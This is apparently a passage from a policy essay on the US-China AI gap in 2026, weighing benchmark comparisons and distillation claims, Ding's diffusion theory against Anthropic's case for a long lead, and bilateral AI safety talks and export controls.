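Researchers now mostly compare the best models themselves, which was hardly possible in 2018, when few systems did the same range of tasks. One of the more careful comparisons is by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, alongside American models including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. These are some of the scores:

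| Field | Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 97% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% |
| Software engineering | PortBench (not public) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | 79% | 46% |
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% |

To combine the tests, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations. It gives each model *i* a capability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

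1 / (1 + e^−(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*))

A computer then finds the values that best fit all the results. On CAISI's scale, where every 200 points triples the odds of success, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so on a task that DeepSeek solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 about as good as GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier.

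CAISI is part of the US government, so it has an interest in the result. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its set-up. The model was only about two months behind on DeepSeek's preferred tests. But DeepSeek estimated in its technical paper that the lag was three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

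The single figure of eight months has the same weakness as Ding's index. CAISI gave its five fields equal weight, as Ding did with his four drivers, and the average hides near-parity in mathematics and a very large gap in cybersecurity. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the lag in months also depends on whether an analyst matches a Chinese model to the next American model above it, the next one below it, or a trend line.

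Other measures made the gap look very small. Stanford's AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent in April, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Rogelberg (2026) explains that this figure is based on Arena scores. Arena ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, and those people may not notice a difference that shows up in ten hours of programming. Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 6 per cent across a set of leading benchmarks in June, down from 9 per cent in May, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*.

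In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, from the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, reports that only the two newest American models beat K3 on a ranking by the independent tester Artificial Analysis. It also quotes a report by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, "China has caught up in frontier AI". Axios ran an equally definite headline, *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

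A week after the release, American and British government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate test with 41 software flaws, the best American models took full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so customers would see a somewhat smaller difference, but these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that China had caught up in every field.

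The general rankings moved the same way in the autumn. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. At the end of that month, Artificial Analysis revised its index to include more real software engineering, scientific tasks, hard reasoning and unpublished questions. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why have American models pulled ahead again?"), by the AI entrepreneur 祁 (2026), reported that by early December no Chinese model was in the top ten. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came twelfth with 47. It had been fourth under the old rules.

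Changing the test can't make a model worse, so the earlier figures probably overstated how capable Chinese models were. 祁 thought the revision was reasonable because what matters now is whether a model can finish complex coding work and act on its own for long periods. CAISI's April results support him, since DeepSeek V4 did much worse on PortBench and the cybersecurity test than on mathematics.

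Most estimates that measure the gap in months put it between four and nine. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in late November of a lag of up to nine months. The gap narrowed through 2025 and the first half of 2026, and has probably grown since.

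### Open-weight models

China's position is much stronger in open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and adapt. CFR judged that DeepSeek V4 was probably the best open model when it came out. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had the strongest cyber abilities of any open model in June, and Kimi K3 overtook it in July.

Several Chinese companies have held the lead at different times. In November 2025, CAISI noted that more and more Chinese developers were producing leading open models. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three leading companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones.

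Price is part of the appeal of Chinese models. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, the American model closest to it in ability and price, and found DeepSeek cheaper on five of seven tests. Across the seven, DeepSeek ranged from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. A business that wants to run a good model on its own computers, but does not need the best, may well choose a Chinese one. In 2019 Ding counted the open-source tools at the foundation of the industry as an American advantage. Chinese companies now supply many of the open models that developers build on, which do not fit obviously into any of his three layers.

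### How much of the catching up was distillation?

In distillation, a developer asks a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The method is common and much cheaper than working out from scratch how to produce answers of that quality. American officials accuse Chinese companies of using it to take American firms' work. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reported accusations of intellectual property theft in July, along with new threats from the Trump administration.

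The dispute is mostly about how much difference distillation made. In November, Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington saw it as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several.

The uneven results fit the official's view. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does so well in general rankings and so badly at cyberattacks. A model that has learned from another's answers may be good at the kinds of question its developer asked that other model, and weaker at long tasks that depend on trial and error. But the same pattern could also arise because developers everywhere prepare their models for the well-known public tests, and DeepSeek V4 looked best on the tests that DeepSeek had picked.

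祁 gives more credit to Chinese engineering: better algorithms, better model designs, and more efficient training by companies that had far less computing power than their American rivals. Distillation cannot account for all of that, because a company still has to design and train a model that can learn from the answers, and then run it cheaply. But distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it can help a company follow closely but cannot by itself put it ahead.

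American companies are now trying to stop others from learning from their models in this way. If Chinese models fall further behind, that will be some evidence for the official's view, but the widening gap could also have other causes. Export controls are limiting Chinese developers, and 祁 suspects that American companies are speeding up by using their own AI to build the next generation.

### Whether "about half" still means anything

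The ratio of 17 to 33 compared China's share of the world's chips, phones, experts and companies with that of the United States. It did not mean that Chinese AI was half as good, and updating the index would not produce a useful number now. The 2026 AI Index reports that China had 69.7 per cent of AI patent filings and 23.2 per cent of publications. It also reports private investment in AI of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. An index-maker could show China far ahead or far behind by choosing among these proxies. The only commercial measure on which China led, start-up funding in 2017, was a poor guide to what came next.

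Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 47 against 65 doesn't provide a better ratio either, because scoring 72 per cent as many points does not mean a model has 72 per cent of the ability. The United States is still ahead overall and chips are still China's most serious weakness, so two of the judgements behind "about half" have held up better than the number itself.

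## Is it a race, and can the two countries cooperate?

When Wiblin asked whether an AI arms race was coming, Ding said he expected competition over particular military uses of AI, but not on the scale of the Cold War. Americans worried about a "missile gap" then because the superpowers could count each other's nuclear missiles, but nobody can count an army's AI in the same way. Ding thought AI would help armed forces by improving many things at once, including logistics, communications and the handling of information. He also expected a wider contest over which country could use AI throughout its economy.

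Ding preferred to compare AI with electricity, as Toner had done on the same podcast. A generator was useless without transmission lines, utilities and factories redesigned so that workers could run each machine at its own speed instead of linking them all to a central steam engine. He wanted people to talk about AI in that much detail. Wiblin pointed out that the comparison is imperfect because software can spread much faster than power lines.

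Ding also agreed with Wiblin that talk of a "tech cold war" could be self-fulfilling. Agencies that say they are falling behind get more money. Journalists have an obvious story in a new cold war and none in a pleasant meeting between officials. Ding was just as sceptical of "decoupling", the idea that the American and Chinese technology industries are separating. Nobody had a good measure of it, so people could pick one field where ties were weakening and conclude that they were weakening everywhere.

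Better measurement might calm both countries, but military AI, which they fear most, is also the hardest to measure. Companies' use of AI produces economic data, whereas armies rarely try out drone swarms in real battles.

### Techno-nationalism and its distortions

Robert Reich, later President Clinton's labour secretary, coined the term "techno-nationalism" to describe American reactions to Japan's technology. In the London talk, Ding gave an example of how people distort each of techno-nationalism's three beliefs.

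| Belief | Distortion |
|---|---|
| Technology drives rivalry between states | Commentators call Chinese AI a "Sputnik moment" without saying what the race is for |
| A state needs technological autonomy | A vice president of ITIF, a Washington think tank, recommends suspending all scientific and technical cooperation with China |
| The nation is the right unit for technology policy | The investor Kai-Fu Lee writes that countries relying on foreign firms' AI will have to negotiate with those firms' governments |

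Ding did not object to a moderate desire for autonomy. He told Wiblin and Harris that it was reasonable to worry about depending on Huawei, or any other single supplier, for a whole phone network. But he said ending all cooperation would also hurt American companies and research, and would remove a way for the two sides to build trust.

He disagreed with Lee, saying that Google, Facebook and Microsoft have their own interests and want to do business in many countries. He also questioned an assumption he expected most of his audience to share, that a country grows faster if it spends more on research. He said scholars dispute this because knowledge now crosses borders so easily that other countries may get much of the benefit.

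Evidence from 2026 gives this last argument less support. Manus tried to act as an international company, but the Chinese government stopped its sale to Meta. A state can treat companies as its arms even if they don't see themselves that way.

### From machine tools to great powers

Ding drew his alternative from the late nineteenth century, when the United States and Germany overtook Britain as industrial powers. Historians often credit new industries such as electricity, chemicals and steel, and Germany was ahead in several of them. Ding thought this explanation was wrong, because the new industries took so long to spread that they probably had little effect on productivity until after 1914.

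He pointed instead to American machine tools. Turret lathes and milling machines cut metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts, which manufacturers used in firearms, sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. The machines were unglamorous, but they raised productivity in one industry after another.

Ding gave this as one example near the end of a talk in 2019. In his 2024 book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he turned it into a general theory and applied it to three industrial revolutions. He says a country rises by spreading a general-purpose technology more widely than its rivals do, which takes many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors. The usual explanation is that a country rises by dominating the most important new industries. Japan is a useful test because it led in several high-technology industries in the late twentieth century and still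 did not overtake the United States.

For AI, the theory suggests watching factories more closely than laboratories. In the talk, Ding proposed the industrial internet, which can predict when factory equipment will need maintenance, as a possible modern equivalent of machine tools. The Chinese state-owned company CASIC was building a platform for it, in competition with Germany's Siemens and America's General Electric. CASIC and Siemens also agreed to work together, and Xi Jinping and Angela Merkel attended the signing.

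The diffusion argument still implies a race, but a slower one in which a few months' lead in the best models matters little.

### Anthropic's case for a long lead

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, believes there is much less time. It published its argument, *2028*, on 14 May 2026, the day Donald Trump and Xi began a summit in Beijing. The company expects "transformative" AI by 2028 and compares it to a country of geniuses in a data centre.

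The argument starts with computing power, where the United States and its allies have a large lead. Developers with more chips can run more experiments and so find better methods. AI models are also doing more of the research themselves, so an advantage in chips should produce better models, which then help build their successors. A small early lead could therefore grow into a large one.

Anthropic thinks that if a new model is good at autonomous targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms, a government could deploy it in "weeks, not years". The Chinese military already buys commercial AI, including DeepSeek models for coordinating unmanned vehicles. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression at home, and AI could remove that limit.

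Anthropic also argues that if American and Chinese developers are level, both will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will be reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. It believes tighter controls could give the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months, enough time for democracies to set the rules. It supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks the talks will go best if the United States is well ahead.

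Chhabra (2025) had made much the same case to a Senate subcommittee the previous December, in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. He called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important factor that policymakers could control. He wanted Washington to keep blocking sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, and to block sales of the older H200 too. Chhabra is Anthropic's head of national security, so his testimony is not a second, independent opinion. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and stands to gain from the policies it recommends.

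Both sources consider diffusion. Chhabra said the United States could sprint ahead in building models and still lose the "marathon" if its companies and government were slow to use them. He noted that China's manufacturing and defence base was more than twice the size of America's and its shipbuilding capacity more than 200 times as large, which could help it turn powerful AI into goods and weapons. In the worse of Anthropic's two scenarios, Chinese models are still slightly behind in 2028, but China gains the advantage by using them more widely. Ding and Anthropic agree that adoption matters but disagree about how long it takes and which country is better at it.

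### Ding's reply

About two weeks later, Ding published a rebuttal in ChinAI, *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding, who grew up an evangelical Christian and still goes to church, compared Anthropic's confidence to that of believers who are sure the end times are near.

Ding first addressed when AI might become smarter than almost all humans at almost everything. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected this by 2026 or 2027, and the company was now talking about 2028. Ding said he had been hearing since 2017 that such AI was two years away.

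Even if it did arrive on time, Ding did not think it would change the balance of power within weeks. He had researched more than ten general-purpose technologies for his book, and all of them spread slowly. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and did so mainly through communications, transport and logistics rather than new weapons. Anthropic supported its claim of "weeks" by discussing the war in Ukraine, where weapons are now developed and tested very quickly. Ding replied that people had exaggerated the use of AI in drones there.

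He also denied that China would be better at adoption. It has large cloud computing companies, but its businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. He argues in a forthcoming article that the Chinese military also uses civilian technology, facilities and staff less efficiently than the American military does.

Ding was not convinced that a large American lead would make anyone safer. He cited a mathematical model of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues, in which adding teams can make the outcome better or worse. The model only weakly supports his view, because it concerns how many teams there are, not how far ahead one of them is. A better objection is that American companies also race each other. A two-year lead over China would not protect Anthropic from competition by OpenAI or Google, and it would make AI safer only if the leading companies or their government used the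 time to work on safety.

The dispute matters for export controls because their benefits come early and many of their drawbacks come later. If AI transforms national power by 2028, slowing China down for two years could be very valuable. If the change takes ten years or more, China has time to build its own advanced chips and rearrange its supply chains, and later American controls would have less effect.

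### AI that speeds up AI research

A reader who admired Ding's book commented under the issue that Ding had not taken seriously the chance of massive improvement in a short time. The reader wrote that, except for one sentence, Ding had dismissed the possibility that AI would improve itself.

That is a serious gap in the argument. An AI system that can do research may shorten the wait for the next system, and one that can write software and plan work may also remove some of the obstacles to using it. Ding's historical cases contain nothing comparable. Electricity, for example, could not design a better generator or work out how to rearrange a factory's machines. The long delays in those cases are therefore a weaker guide to AI than Ding's confidence suggests.

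Ding's one piece of evidence about AI itself was OpenAI's attempt to build a software product with three engineers and no hand-written code. For a time, the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work. Their main job became designing the AI agents' environment, specifying their goals and checking the results. Ding argued that if three engineers at an AI company had to change their jobs this much, a whole economy or army would need a long time to adapt.

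Anthropic gave a counterexample. With access to the company's Mythos Preview model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month of 2026 than in all of 2025. They already had the code, the staff and a process for fixing bugs, so they could use a better bug-finder almost immediately.

The two cases are consistent if the speed of adoption depends on how much an organisation has to change. A military hacking unit resembles the Firefox team, and could probably use a stronger model within weeks. A navy's supply system or a car factory would have to change far more. China's low rate of cloud adoption is good evidence about how quickly a factory would adopt AI, but weak evidence about a hacking unit.

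By the end of 2026, Ding's joke about AI always being two years away looked much less convincing. Models were improving very quickly and doing a growing share of the work at leading laboratories, which 祁 suspected was one reason American companies had pulled ahead again. Forecasts slipping by a year or so offers little reassurance if the technology keeps getting closer to what they predicted. The evidence on adoption supports Ding more. Few Chinese companies had even managed to record their data as an asset, and the "AI Plus" programme still depended on thousands of schools, firms and local officials. Anthropic's timetable is therefore plausible for cyberattacks and AI research itself, but Ding's is still more useful for factories and most of the economy.

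### Standards bodies and Cold War physicists

Ding said in the talk that China was "indispensable" to governing AI, borrowing a term that former US secretary of state Madeleine Albright had used for the United States. Most accounts ranked China as the world's second power, and its internet giants did much of the research on AI. Ding argued that China would be indispensable even if its capability were overrated, because other countries use it to justify their own choices. According to his leaked notes for testimony, for instance, Mark Zuckerberg was to answer talk of breaking up Facebook by saying that America needed big technology companies to compete with China.

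When Wiblin asked whether a future American government could cooperate closely with China on AI safety, Ding replied that cooperation was already happening, if one defined safety broadly. Chinese banks and companies from several countries were working on joint standards for logging in with one's face instead of a password. They had to agree on accuracy, cost, the number of facial features to check and protection against hackers. Ding called it a toy example of the agreements that more powerful AI would need.

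A common standard for face recognition is a very small example of cooperation. It helps every company that sells face-recognition products, so they all have a reason to agree to it. An agreement to delay a dangerous but profitable model, however, would cost each of them money.

Ding's other examples were unofficial talks. "Track II" dialogues bring together private experts from rival countries, and "track 1.5" dialogues include some officials. They rarely make news, and their model is the Pugwash movement, whose conferences let American and Soviet scientists talk privately during the Cold War. Ding cited Matthew Evangelista, a Cornell scholar who argues that these conversations were crucial in reducing tension.

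Ding rejects the Cold War as a model of competition but uses it to argue for cooperation. The two positions are consistent, since scientists who could talk under the threat of nuclear war can presumably talk now. But his point about counting is a problem for arms control as well as for the idea of an arms race. The superpowers could limit missiles by treaty partly because they could count them, and AI would be harder to limit this way if nobody can count it.

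Ding thought Washington could cooperate with China and still be tough on it. He favoured a more adversarial approach on some issues, but not treating China as an existential enemy to oppose on everything. He noted that China, like the United States, had complied when it lost disputes at the World Trade Organization, and he wanted more bodies with that kind of power. He also thought governments should probably speak out about Xinjiang, because he believed China had acknowledged its re-education camps only after foreigners drew attention to them. Chhabra, by contrast, called admitting China to the trade organisation strategic folly and warned that relaxing chip controls could look just as bad in hindsight.

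### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The two governments have now gone well beyond the examples Ding had in 2019. At the Beijing summit in May 2026, they agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (July 2026). Former American officials told Chow that the talks could give Washington useful insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities, which is a reason to talk even if the two sides don't trust each other. Otherwise the summit produced few major new deals, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026).

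Much of the follow-up went through trade officials. On 30 July, China's vice premier, He Lifeng, held a video call with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the US trade representative about carrying out what the leaders had agreed, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two sides discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations in September. This arrangement gives AI regular attention from senior officials, but those officials also negotiate tariffs.

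Xi visited the White House later that month. He urged safeguards to keep AI under human control while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed on two things, which Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, described:

- a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, named after Trump's preferred term for AI, with the next meeting due by November
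- a channel through which each government can contact the other about serious AI incidents

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the AI safety channel and promised to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries. Neither side explained what would count as an incident or how much it would have to tell the other.

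Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. This supports Anthropic's warning that competition makes governments unwilling to regulate, and Ding's complaint that Americans use China as an argument against rules at home.

Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in command of them. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also warned against illusions about their differences. After the meeting, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This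 is broader than President Biden and Xi's 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But Bessent was describing the agreement in a television interview, and "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a long list of them.

### Controls on both sides

The talks have not settled the dispute over technology. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) reported that the two sides still disagreed about AI chips and export controls at the November summit. A day later, analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed fresh American curbs on AI chips among the main threats to the truce. The new curbs came on top of the restrictions of 2022 and 2024.

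China has controls of its own, and in 2026 it limited American access to its AI companies by undoing the Manus sale and telling some start-ups not to accept American capital without approval. Chhabra had warned the Senate that Beijing wanted a lopsided bargain in which America would supply its most advanced technology in exchange for licences to buy basic commodities such as rare earths and magnets.

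Ding feared that talk of decoupling would help bring it about, and this has partly come true, since both governments now restrict trade or investment in the name of security. American controls may have made China's drive to make its own chips more urgent, but they did not start it. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its "Made in China 2025" strategy and its national chip fund years before the controls began.

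The two industries are still closely connected. The American start-up Perplexity offers its subscribers a Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, as ChinAI notes. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. They can do this because American export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Anthropic wants the US government to block such access.

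Export controls on chips could make one kind of agreement harder to enforce. Ding mentions "on-chip verification", in which the chips themselves would help show whether a developer was keeping to agreed limits. This could give the two countries something to count when checking compliance. But American-designed chips can help show what Chinese developers are doing only if those developers use them, and the controls are meant to stop them from getting the best ones.
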